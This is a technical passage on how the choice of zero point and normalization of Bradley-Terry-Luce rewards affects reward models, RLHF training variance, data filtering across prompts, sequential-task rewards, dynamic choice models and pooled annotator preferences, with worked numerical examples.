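| Design | A at zero | B at zero | Sum zero | Average variance of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from A to D | $6v$ | $4v$ | $2.5v$ | $1.67v$ |
| Star centred on A | $3v$ | $5v$ | $2.25v$ | $1.5v$ |

Moving along a row changes only how the analyst reports the estimates, while switching from the path to the star changes the estimates themselves. The analyst can choose the reference after seeing the data, as long as judges have compared it with at least one other item, but has to choose the design before collecting the data.

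### Penalties and priors

A penalty on the squared size of the rewards depends on the zero point. For given reward differences, the sum of squares is smallest when the rewards sum to zero. A fit that penalizes all four rewards equally and imposes no constraint will therefore produce rewards that sum to zero in a connected stratum.

If the analyst instead sets A's reward to zero and penalizes the other three rewards, the penalty pulls them towards A's, which changes the reward differences. An example is the earlier fit to a consistent judge's single label on each pair of the sorted path, with a penalty of half the sum of squared rewards.

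| Penalized rewards | B minus A | C minus B | D minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| B, C and D, with A fixed at zero | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Both rows use the same labels and penalty weight, yet the gap between A and B almost disappears in the second. This is an extreme case, because three labels can't outweigh the penalty. With many labels, the two fits agree.

Priors behave the same way, because maximizing the posterior probability is maximum likelihood with a penalty. If each reward has an independent normal prior with variance $\tau^2$, every difference has prior variance $2\tau^2$. Fixing A at zero reduces this to $\tau^2$ for differences that involve A. This amounts to believing that A is closer in reward to the other answers than they are to each other, which few analysts who chose A for convenience would believe. Fang and colleagues also list Dirichlet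 priors, which already include a normalization because they apply to strengths that sum to one.

The simplest safeguard is to penalize only differences between rewards, or deviations from the stratum's mean reward. The analyst can then pick the reference after fitting the rewards.

### Non-linear transformations

Developers sometimes apply a nonlinear function to rewards before training on them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses a reward model fitted with the BTL loss and maps its output to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. The result depends on the zero point because the logistic function is steep near zero and nearly flat far from it.

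| Zero point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at zero | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Sum zero | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.818 |
| D at zero | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

D still has the highest value in every row, but other decisions can change. For example, C for certain and a coin toss between B and D are both worth 2 on the original scale. After the transformation, C is better with A at zero (0.881 against 0.842), but the coin toss is better with D at zero (0.310 against 0.269).

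The choice of zero point also changes the penalized policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference policy as before, training on the transformed rewards gives D a probability of 0.53 when A's reward is set to zero and 0.84 when the rewards sum to zero. Subtracting a group average *after* the transformation doesn't remove this difference, because the transformation has already changed the gaps between rewards.

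If a reference action has reward zero, the transformed reward is the probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference. A policy that maximizes the average transformed reward therefore maximizes its win rate against the reference, which is a sensible goal if the reference is a good baseline. The transformed reward has no such interpretation when the zero point is arbitrary.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which describes a method for training software-engineering agents, avoids the problem by centring the scores first. The agent's own model compares its attempts at a task, separately for each outcome, and a regularized BTL fit converts these judgements into scores. The method then subtracts the group's mean, divides by its standard deviation, sets small values to zero and bounds the rest with a hyperbolic tangent. In the running example, the standardized scores would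 be −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, regardless of the fit's zero point.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the unit of reward. Four near-ties with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would get practically the same scores as four attempts with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This may be acceptable for the method, which uses only each attempt's relative position within its group, but the scores are no longer in log-odds.

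### Why developers centre rewards

Developers adjust the zero point to reduce noise during training, even though it does not affect the optimal policy. A standard method samples a response, multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and moves the language model's weights in that direction. Since probabilities sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the policy. Subtracting $c$ from the reward therefore leaves the average step unchanged, but it can greatly change how much the steps vary.

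The next table gives this variance for one sampled response at the start of training, when the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In this example, the policy has one parameter for each of the four answers, and the variance given is the sum of the variances of the four parameters' steps.

| Zero point | Rewards of A to D | Variance of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred, level 10 | 10 to 13 | 81.7 |
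| D at zero | −3 to 0 | 2.4 |
| A at zero | 0 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Mean zero under the policy | −0.8 to 2.2 | 0.63 |
| Sum zero | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Log-partition zero | −1.40 to 1.60 | 0.50 |

No constant can reduce the variance below 0.49, so the last three rows are close to the best possible. Using the uncentred rewards would require over 160 times as many samples as using the log-partition rule for the same precision.

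The log-partition rule also helps at the end of training. Once the policy reaches $\pi^*$, each response's reward minus its drift penalty, $r_i - \beta\log(\pi^*(i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(i))$, equals $\beta \log Z$. If $\beta \log Z$ is zero, every step is zero and the noise vanishes. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this to explain why conventional RLHF can be unstable: without the normalizing term, the gradient may have high variance, and learning the term with a separate network can be difficult.

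#### Early reward models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early reward model for language, trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. After training, the developers shifted its output so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries had a mean score of zero. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the developers of InstructGPT added a bias to their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean score of zero, because the loss is invariant to shifts in the reward.

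Both teams subtracted a single constant for all prompts. This removes a large common level, like the 10 in the table, but the reward model may still score every response to one prompt at around 4 and every response to another at around −4. These remaining offsets add noise.

Subtracting the reward of a *baseline response* to the same prompt deals with this. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that some earlier work used a human-written completion as the baseline, and interprets the completion's reward as a one-sample estimate of the log-partition term. The estimate is rough, because even if the completion came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its reward would average 0.8 in the example, whereas the log-partition term is 1.40. The error doesn't change the optimal policy, but a baseline whose reward is far from those of the model's usual responses can add noise. If the human-written answer were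 as good as D, the variance of a step would be 2.4, which is higher than when A's reward is set to zero.

#### Centring penalties

Another approach is to centre the rewards while fitting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean reward under the current policy at each prompt. It says that TRL, a library for training language models, does this with a coefficient that adds a penalty for non-zero mean rewards to the reward model's loss.

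Subtracting a mean after the fit preserves every reward difference, but a penalty is part of the fit and may change the differences. A penalty on the squared mean of a whole stratum is harmless when each response has its own free reward, because a shift can bring the mean to zero without changing any difference. If the penalty instead applies to the squared sum of the two rewards in each compared pair, no shift can bring it to zero on the path from A to D. The sum-zero rewards give sums of −2, 0 and 2 for the three pairs, and the fit can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the differences, though a small coefficient keeps this distortion small.

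#### Centring within a group of responses

Developers now often sample several responses to the same prompt and centre the rewards within that group. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) draws at least two independent responses per prompt and corrects the centred rewards so that the average training step stays correct.

The correction is necessary because each response's own reward is part of the group mean. With $G$ responses, subtracting that mean shrinks the average step by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. Multiplying the centred rewards by $G/(G-1)$ undoes this, and is the same as comparing each response with the mean of the others:

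$$\frac{G}{G-1}\Big(r_g - \frac1G\sum_{h} r_h\Big) = r_g - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{h \ne g} r_h.$$

Suppose the model generates A twice, B once and D once. The group mean is 1, the centred rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 2, and the corrected ones are −1.33, −1.33, 0 and 2.67. The group mean estimates the mean under the policy, which is 0.8, so group centring is a sampled version of the third normalization. It removes each prompt's offset without a reference response or a separate network trained to predict the offset. However, the zero point changes from group to group. B's corrected reward is 0 in this group but would be −0.5 in a group of only A, B and D, where the other two rewards average 1.5.

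### When pairwise losses help

Choices between two responses carry no information about a prompt's level. Numerical ratings do, but developers sometimes turn ratings into pairs anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when this improves the learned reward. They assume that the true reward of action $a$ in context $x$ (a prompt, for instance) is

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x),$$

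where the learner can represent $f^*$ but perhaps not the baseline $b^*$, which depends only on the context. *Value regression* fits the ratings themselves by least squares. *Value difference regression* fits the differences between ratings in the same context, from which $b^*$ cancels.

Differences in baseline between prompts can reverse the sign of the slope in a pointwise fit. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of some feature. One prompt has a baseline of 0 and two responses with feature values 2 and 3, so their ratings are 2 and 3. Another has a baseline of 6 and responses with feature values 0 and 1, so their ratings are 6 and 7. A least-squares line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of −1.4, so it ranks the worse response higher at both prompts. The rating difference within each prompt gives the correct slope of 1.

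Value difference regression, which fits all pairs by least squares, gives the same result as centring the ratings and the predictions within each context before fitting. This is because, in any group of $n$ numbers, the squared differences over all pairs add up to $n$ times the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For 0, 1, 2 and 3, both quantities equal 20. With centring, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

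When the learner chooses among a finite set of candidate functions, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for the pairwise method that lacks the misspecification term in the pointwise bound. They also construct a case in which the pointwise method keeps choosing badly with high probability, while the probability that the pairwise method has any regret falls exponentially as the number of contexts grows.

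For linear functions, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise method is always better. Taking differences between ratings removes the bias from the baseline, but it also discards information if the absolute ratings were meaningful. The loss is worst when the responses in a context rarely differ in the feature that matters. A simulation with 200 contexts and eight responses each varied both the baseline and how often the responses differed in that feature. Without a baseline, the pointwise method had lower regret in every instance where such differences occurred. When they occurred at a rate of only 2%, the pairwise method came to have lower regret as the baseline grew.

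Another experiment compared both methods on 1,000 real prompts, with 1,000 responses each from a small Llama model. Both methods used linear scorers on the model's internal features, and three existing reward models supplied the ratings. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

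These results support differencing when ratings have prompt-specific offsets and there are many responses per prompt. They may overstate the benefit for human ratings, because a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary offset at each prompt, which differencing removes. The theory covers only squared losses, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss of the BTL model.

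## Comparing rewards across strata

Suppose judges compare a refusal with a good answer at prompt 1, and a refusal, a good answer and a bad answer at prompt 2. The good answer's reward is two units above the refusal's at prompt 1 and one unit above it at prompt 2, where the bad answer's reward is six units below the refusal's. A developer has room for one more training example and wants the better of the two good answers. The developer can't use the fitted rewards to choose, because which good answer has the higher reward depends on the normalization.

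| Normalization | Prompt 1: refusal | Prompt 1: answer | Prompt 2: refusal | Prompt 2: answer | Prompt 2: bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Sum zero | −1 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 | −4.33 |

The answer to prompt 1 ranks higher when the refusal is set at zero (2 against 1), but the answer to prompt 2 ranks higher when rewards sum to zero (2.67 against 1). Both rows fit the judges' choices equally well and differ only in their predictions for a comparison no judge made, between the two answers. The top row implies that judges would prefer the answer to prompt 1 with probability 0.731, while the bottom row implies 0.159.

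The bad answer causes the reversal by lowering the mean at prompt 2. Without it, the answer to prompt 2 would have a sum-zero reward of 0.5 and rank below the answer to prompt 1. Any bad answer more than one unit below the refusal reverses the order.

Each normalization becomes an assumption when someone compares rewards across prompts. Setting the reward for refusing to zero assumes that refusing is equally good at every prompt. Making rewards sum to zero assumes that the responses judges compared are, on average, equally good at every prompt. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026), a paper on economic choice models, warns that analysts easily confuse "identified" with "identified under normalization". Percentage changes in reward also depend on the zero point, so a reward of 2 is not "twice as good" as a reward of 1.

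Gains within a prompt are safer to compare across prompts. Replacing the refusal with the answer raises the reward by 2 at prompt 1 and by 1 at prompt 2 under every normalization, so a developer who can improve only one prompt could use these gains to choose which. This comparison still requires judges to be equally noisy at both prompts, because the unit of reward depends on the noise.

### Filtering a pool of responses

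Developers compare rewards across prompts when they filter training data by scoring responses to many prompts, pooling them and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged but can change which responses pass the filter. Common benchmarks for reward models compare only responses to the same prompt, so they can't detect the added function.

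The Poolwise protocol keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring responses and measures their average human rating. It reports ranking accuracy within prompts separately. The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 by one annotator. Keeping 30% of the responses leaves 454. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters achieved 3.20 to 3.33.

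Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then centred each score by subtracting the mean score of 12 other responses that two small language models had generated for the same prompt. This is a sampled version of the mean-zero normalization, and it made the selection worse for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
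|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two ratings. For the Skywork-V2 model, centring removed about three quarters of the advantage over random selection. Two commercial language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. On another benchmark, centring also reduced the share of selected responses that followed their instructions exactly, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

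Most of the possible improvement was in how the 454 places were divided among prompts. With each reward model's rankings within prompts unchanged, the best division would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the rankings as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best division partly reflects chance errors in the single rating that each response received.

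It is less clear that better selection leads to a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered either by raw scores or by centred scores. The two filters kept quite different data, but neither of two automated judges detected a difference between the resulting models.

### Why reward models have a level at each prompt

Three of the six reward models were trained on pairwise comparisons with the BTL loss, which does not determine the reward level at each prompt. Removing these levels hurt the three models about as much as it hurt the models trained on ratings, or more, although it should not have hurt them if the levels were arbitrary.

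The likely reason is that a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. Weights that give accurate answers higher scores on one prompt also do so on others, so if all the responses to a prompt are inaccurate, they all tend to score low. On HelpSteer, the correlation across prompts between a reward model's mean score and the mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The agreement between mean scores and human ratings therefore depends on how the responses fit their prompt, not just on their wording.

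The loss does not constrain the rest of the level, so it depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the course of training. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the average human rating hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. The models' average scores were also lower for longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings did not differ clearly. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

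#### The rank condition for linear rewards

For a linear reward, one can state exactly when shared parameters identify differences between prompts. Let the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ be $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. Put the feature difference of each compared pair in a row of a matrix $D$. The choice probabilities determine $D\theta$ and nothing else about $\theta$, so the reward difference between $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ is identified exactly when

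$$\phi(x,y) - \phi(x',y') \in \text{row space of } D.$$

If this condition fails, the weights can change in a way that alters the reward difference between prompts without changing any choice probability. If the rank of $D$ equals the number of features, all the weights are identified, and so is every reward difference between prompts. Chen and Tan's coverage condition is weaker because it covers only reward differences within a state.

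A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses in a pair, so its column in $D$ is zero and $D$ cannot have full rank. In the earlier example, friendliness adds 1 to the reward and correctness adds 2. Comparisons within prompts can determine both weights, and the analyst may then conclude that a correct but unfriendly answer to one prompt is one unit better than a friendly but incorrect answer to another. Suppose we add a third feature for whether the prompt is about medicine. Its weight can be any number without affecting the fit, and the difference in reward between the two answers changes by that number if only one of the prompts is medical.

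Leaving out the medical feature restores full rank, but it assumes that the feature's weight is zero. Two answers that are equally friendly and equally correct then have the same reward, even if they answer different prompts. No number of comparisons within prompts can test this assumption.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Judges can link strata directly by choosing between responses to different prompts. Each cross-prompt pair that joins two components removes one free constant. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 999 such pairs would leave a single constant for the whole dataset.

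When the linked answers are equally good, a star of links gives much more precise estimates than a path, as it does within a prompt. With 100 labels per link and one linked answer per prompt, the typical standard error of a difference between prompts is 0.28 units for a star and 3.7 for a path.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested comparisons across prompts using existing reward models as simulated annotators. A language model generated two responses to each training prompt. The annotators compared either two responses to the same prompt, as is standard, or two responses drawn at random from the whole dataset. Their choices followed the logistic link. The researchers fitted each reward model to 40,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

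Comparing responses across prompts gave better results than comparing them within prompts on two datasets, with six language models and three kinds of reward model. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality and the reward model often learned little from comparisons within prompts. It shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. They attribute the benefit to the greater variety of pairs across prompts.

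The experiment shows that comparisons across prompts can improve rankings within prompts, but not whether people can supply the missing levels. Its simulated annotators scored every response on a single scale, so their scores were comparable between prompts by design. If an annotator model had itself learned from comparisons within prompts, part of that scale would be arbitrary. The test also selected the best response to each prompt separately, so a wrong level at a prompt would not have affected the result.

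Comparing responses to different prompts is harder for people. When asked whether a good poem is better than a correct tax calculation, one judge may consider how well each response answers its prompt, while another may consider which request matters more. Using such comparisons to link strata assumes that the same rewards and link function describe judgments both within and across prompts. Cycles that include several cross-prompt pairs can test part of this assumption.

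### Ratings as a common reference

Ratings of single responses also provide information about levels. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with a fictitious alternative whose reward $\theta_0$ is the same for every item. A response tends to be rated favourably if its reward is above $\theta_0$ and unfavourably if it is below. The analyst estimates $\theta_0$ together with the rewards. In the comparison graph, the fictitious alternative is an extra node with an edge to every rated response, so one rated response per prompt is enough to connect all the prompts.

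Suppose raters can only approve or disapprove of a response, and the probability of approval is the logistic function of the response's reward minus the threshold. If 88.1% approve of the answer to prompt 1 and 73.1% approve of the answer to prompt 2, the answers' rewards are two units and one unit above the threshold, respectively. Both refusals are then at the threshold, and the top row of the table at the start of this section is correct.

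This conclusion requires raters to apply the same threshold at both prompts. If their threshold is one unit lower at prompt 2, they approve of its answer just as often when its true reward is also one unit lower. Neither the ratings nor the comparisons within prompts can reveal this shift. Fageot and colleagues list inconsistent scales among the weaknesses of ratings, along with saturation, where the best items all receive the top score. They find that for a fixed budget, combining ratings with comparisons can beat either alone if the order of the best items matters most and the learner focuses comparisons on them. Ratings can then give rough reward levels, while comparisons separate the top items.

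Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether ratings improve a reward model's levels. For $n$ responses to a prompt with rewards $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, the average squared error splits into

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac1n\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The last term is the error in the prompt's level. If people rate A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 0, 1, 2 and 3, the within-prompt term is 0 and the level term is 1.

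The researchers trained reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways: with this loss, without its level term, and with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger model trained with the correct means selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained without the level term, and 0.11 points higher than those selected by the model trained on shuffled means. A smaller model gave similar results. But leaving out the level term slightly improved ranking accuracy within prompts, from 75.3% to 76.1%, so a developer who chose between these reward models by a standard benchmark would pick the worse one for filtering.

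In another experiment, a model trained on ratings with the correct means selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a BTL model selected. That comparison is harder to interpret because the two losses may also produce different rankings within prompts.

Knowing the strength of each preference doesn't determine how reward levels compare across prompts if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signals such as response times to infer which preferences are stronger, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is large. The method learns from reward differences, so a constant added to every reward for one prompt still cancels.

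### A reference action of equal worth

The remaining way to link strata is to assume that some action has the same reward in every stratum. This can work well when the action has the same consequences in each one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of an engine with either low or high mileage. In each state, the owner keeps the engine or replaces it. The table shows the true rewards, the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization, and the rewards when the reward for replacement is set to zero.

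| Mileage and action | True reward | Implicit reward | Replacement at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Low, replace | −0.5 | −1.26 | 0 |
| High, keep | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| High, replace | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0 |

Keeping the engine is 0.8 units better at low mileage than at high mileage. The implicit rewards reverse this order because the log-partition rule shifts the low-mileage rewards by −0.76 and the high-mileage rewards by +0.10. Setting the reward for replacement to zero in both states gives the correct difference of 0.8 because the true reward for replacement is the same in both.

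Refusals and baseline responses are less reliable references because their quality varies from prompt to prompt. Centring rewards on generated responses assumes that those responses are equally good on average at every prompt. On HelpSteer, selecting data by these centred rewards gave worse data than using the reward models' uncentred rewards, even though the levels of the uncentred rewards were imperfect.

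### Rewards in sequential tasks

Levels matter even more when an action also determines the next state. Suppose an agent has ten steps and starts in room 1, where staying has a reward of 1 per step and moving to room 2 has a reward of 0. Judges compare the immediate rewards of actions within each room and find that in room 2, staying is one unit better than going back. These comparisons are the same whether the rewards in room 2 are 1 for staying and 0 for going back, or 2 and 1, but the best plan differs. In the first case, the agent should remain in room 1 and collect a total of 10. In the second, it should move at once and collect 18.

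Comparisons between multi-step stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, can link states. The usual model assumes that the judge adds up the rewards of all steps in each segment and chooses between the totals with the logistic link. Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward raises the total of a segment with $L$ steps by $cL$. This cancels when two segments have equal length, but it changes the gap between segments of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ by $c(L_1 - L_2)$. Researchers commonly use segments of equal length. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses equal-length segments and also requires both to start in the same state.

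An undetermined constant in the per-step reward doesn't affect which behavior is best if every attempt at the task has the same length, but it can if an attempt ends when the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent receives −1 per step, can reach the goal in three steps, and has at most ten. Going straight to the goal gives −3 and wandering gives −10. Adding 2 to every step changes the totals to +3 and +10, so the agent should now avoid the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes this reversal and reports that the problem arose "dramatically" in its experiments.

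Comparing segments of unequal length can determine the constant. With a reward of −1 per step, judges prefer one step to three steps with probability 0.881. With +1 per step, they prefer three steps with the same probability. This works only if judges add up the rewards. A judge who averages the rewards would find the segments equally good, and the analyst would wrongly infer a reward of zero per step.

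*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished task as if it continued forever, with a reward of 0 for every step after the end. A segment that reaches the goal in its first step and then waits for two steps has a total reward of −1, while a segment of three ordinary steps has −3. Both segments have three steps, but the constant no longer cancels because it is added only to the rewards of steps before the end, while the reward of the finished state stays fixed at 0 as a reference.

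Judges may compare segments by *regret* instead of adding up rewards. In the regret model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, judges prefer the segment whose actions fall less far short of the best available ones. A step towards the goal has no regret when each step has a reward of −1, but it does when each step has a reward of +1. Comparisons between segments of equal length can then distinguish the two cases.

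#### What comparisons of trajectories identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) determine exactly what unlimited comparisons reveal about a reward function. They assume that judges compare total discounted rewards under the logistic link with a known temperature. A reward $k$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

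If judges compare all possible segments, of any length and from any starting state, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step, including its absolute level. This result depends on allowing many kinds of comparison, including one between a single step and an empty segment. The empty segment's total reward is zero, so the log-odds give the step's reward. In practice, a judge would have to say whether a step is better than nothing, which is close to rating it.

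If judges compare only whole trajectories that begin in one of the task's starting states, much more remains free. Skalse and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities then determine the reward up to arbitrary changes on steps that the agent can never reach, and up to a type of *potential shaping*. Potential shaping gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, which must be zero for states where the task has ended, and changes the reward to

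$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that enters a state with potential 5 receives a bonus of $5\gamma$ and loses 5 one step later. After discounting, these cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only the first potential survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

If all starting states have the same potential, every trajectory's total reward changes by the same amount, so no choice probability changes. The states in between can have any potentials, so we can't tell from trajectory comparisons whether a step in one state has a higher reward than a step in another.

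Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so this freedom doesn't matter for finding the best policy. The result also explains why the finished state fixes the constant per step. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every step is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In a task that can end, $\Phi$ must be zero in the finished state, so this potential is not allowed.

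### Normalization in dynamic choice models

Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models to infer payoffs from decisions such as when to replace an engine or which crop to plant. In these models, a person in state $s$ picks the action with the highest sum of current payoff, expected future value and random noise. With the usual noise distribution, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their long-run values. To infer current payoffs from these differences, the analyst usually sets the payoff of one action to zero in every state.

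This is a substantive assumption. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows its effect in a model of the choice between corn and soybeans. Let $\tilde u_{\text{corn}}$ and $\tilde u_{\text{soy}}$ be the true payoffs, and let $v(s)$ be the value of planting soybeans for ever from state $s$. If the analyst sets the soybean payoff to zero, the recovered payoff of corn is

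$$u_{\text{corn}}(s) = \tilde u_{\text{corn}}(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} Q_{\text{corn}}(s,s')\,v(s') - v(s),$$

where $Q_{\text{corn}}(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after planting corn. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = v$, averaged over the next state. The recovered payoff therefore depends on how the environment behaved when the analyst collected the data.

The dependence is a problem for *counterfactuals*, which are predictions of what people would do if payoffs or transition probabilities changed. Suppose a machine's owner either maintains or neglects it, then sells it. The machine sells for 4 in good condition and 0 in bad condition. Neglect costs nothing and leaves the machine in good condition with probability 0.25. Maintenance costs 1 and raises the probability to 0.75. Without discounting, maintenance is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ more than neglect, and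 73.1% of owners choose it.

An analyst who sets the payoff of selling to zero in both conditions concludes that maintenance has a payoff of +1, as if owners enjoyed it. These payoffs fit the choices perfectly. The table shows the effects of two changes.

| Change | Maintenance, true model | Maintenance, sale set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Subsidy of 1 for maintenance | 88.1% | 88.1% |
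| Maintenance always leaves the machine in good condition | 88.1% | 73.1% |

The normalized model predicts the effect of the subsidy correctly because the transition probabilities stay the same. It misses the effect of better maintenance entirely because it values a good machine no more than a bad one. If selling paid the same in both conditions, setting that payoff to zero would not cause this error. The same requirement of equal worth applies to refusals.

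Such errors do not show up in the choice data. According to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), data cannot refute the zero normalization without further restrictions, but the normalization is "not completely innocuous" because it may affect counterfactual predictions. For rewards that may depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from observed behaviour can fit that behaviour perfectly and still have any expected value at a given state and action once the transition probabilities there change.

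A suitable reference action reduces the risk. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) describes *renewal actions*, which reset the state, such as replacing a bus engine. A new engine probably costs the same whatever the old one's mileage, so a constant payoff is more plausible for replacing the engine than for keeping it, although the scrap value may vary. If the reference action's payoff varies, the analyst can measure it directly. In the machine example, sale prices are often public, and the analyst could correct the prediction by converting them into log-odds units and using them instead of zeros.

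## When choices do not follow the model

Link inversion returns a number for any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, even if the annotators do not share a reward. Sun and colleagues' derivation of the BTL model gives each answer one fixed reward and assumes that annotator bias has the same logistic distribution for every pair. Real annotators want different things, and they find some pairs much harder to judge than others. The log-odds still summarize their choices but may not equal any annotator's reward difference.

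### Annotators with different rewards

Suppose annotators choose between answers X and Y. X is four units better for 40% of them and two units worse for the other 60%. Each annotator follows the BTL model exactly, and the analyst pools the labels.

| | Probability of choosing X | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| First group (40%) | 0.982 | +4 |
| Second group (60%) | 0.119 | −2 |
| Mean of the true differences | | +0.4 |
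| Inversion of the pooled labels | 0.464 | −0.14 |

X has the higher average reward, yet inversion puts Y ahead. This happens because the log-odds of an average probability are not the average of the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{0.4\,\sigma(4) + 0.6\,\sigma(-2)}{1 - 0.4\,\sigma(4) - 0.6\,\sigma(-2)} = -0.14, \qquad 0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times (-2) = +0.4.$$

The logistic function flattens for large gaps. The first group already chooses X 98% of the time, so increasing its gap from 4 to 40 would raise the pooled probability only to 0.472. Near zero the function is almost straight, so pooling causes little error. If the two gaps were +0.4 and −0.2, inverting the pooled probability would give 0.038, against a true mean of 0.040.

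More labels would not reveal the error, because a population in which everybody places X 0.14 units below Y produces the same pooled probability. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with at least two alternatives and two types of user, no method can learn how the alternatives rank by average reward without information about the annotators.

#### Stratifying by group

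If the analyst knows which group each label came from, the model can be fitted to each group separately. Inverting the choice probabilities 0.982 and 0.119 gives reward differences of +4 and −2, and their weighted mean is +0.4. This requires the members of each group to have nearly the same rewards and each group to have a connected comparison graph. Splitting annotators by age does not help if people of the same age disagree just as much. Strong preferences also take many labels to measure. With 100 labels from each group, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.35, nearly as large as the difference itself.

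Averaging the two gaps also assumes that a unit of reward means the same in both groups, but choices determine each group's gap only relative to that group's temperature. If the first group's temperature is half the second's, its gap of 4 is a gap of 2 on the second group's scale, and the mean becomes −0.4. So stratifying recovers each gap on its own group's scale, but which answer is better on average still depends on how the analyst compares rewards between the groups.

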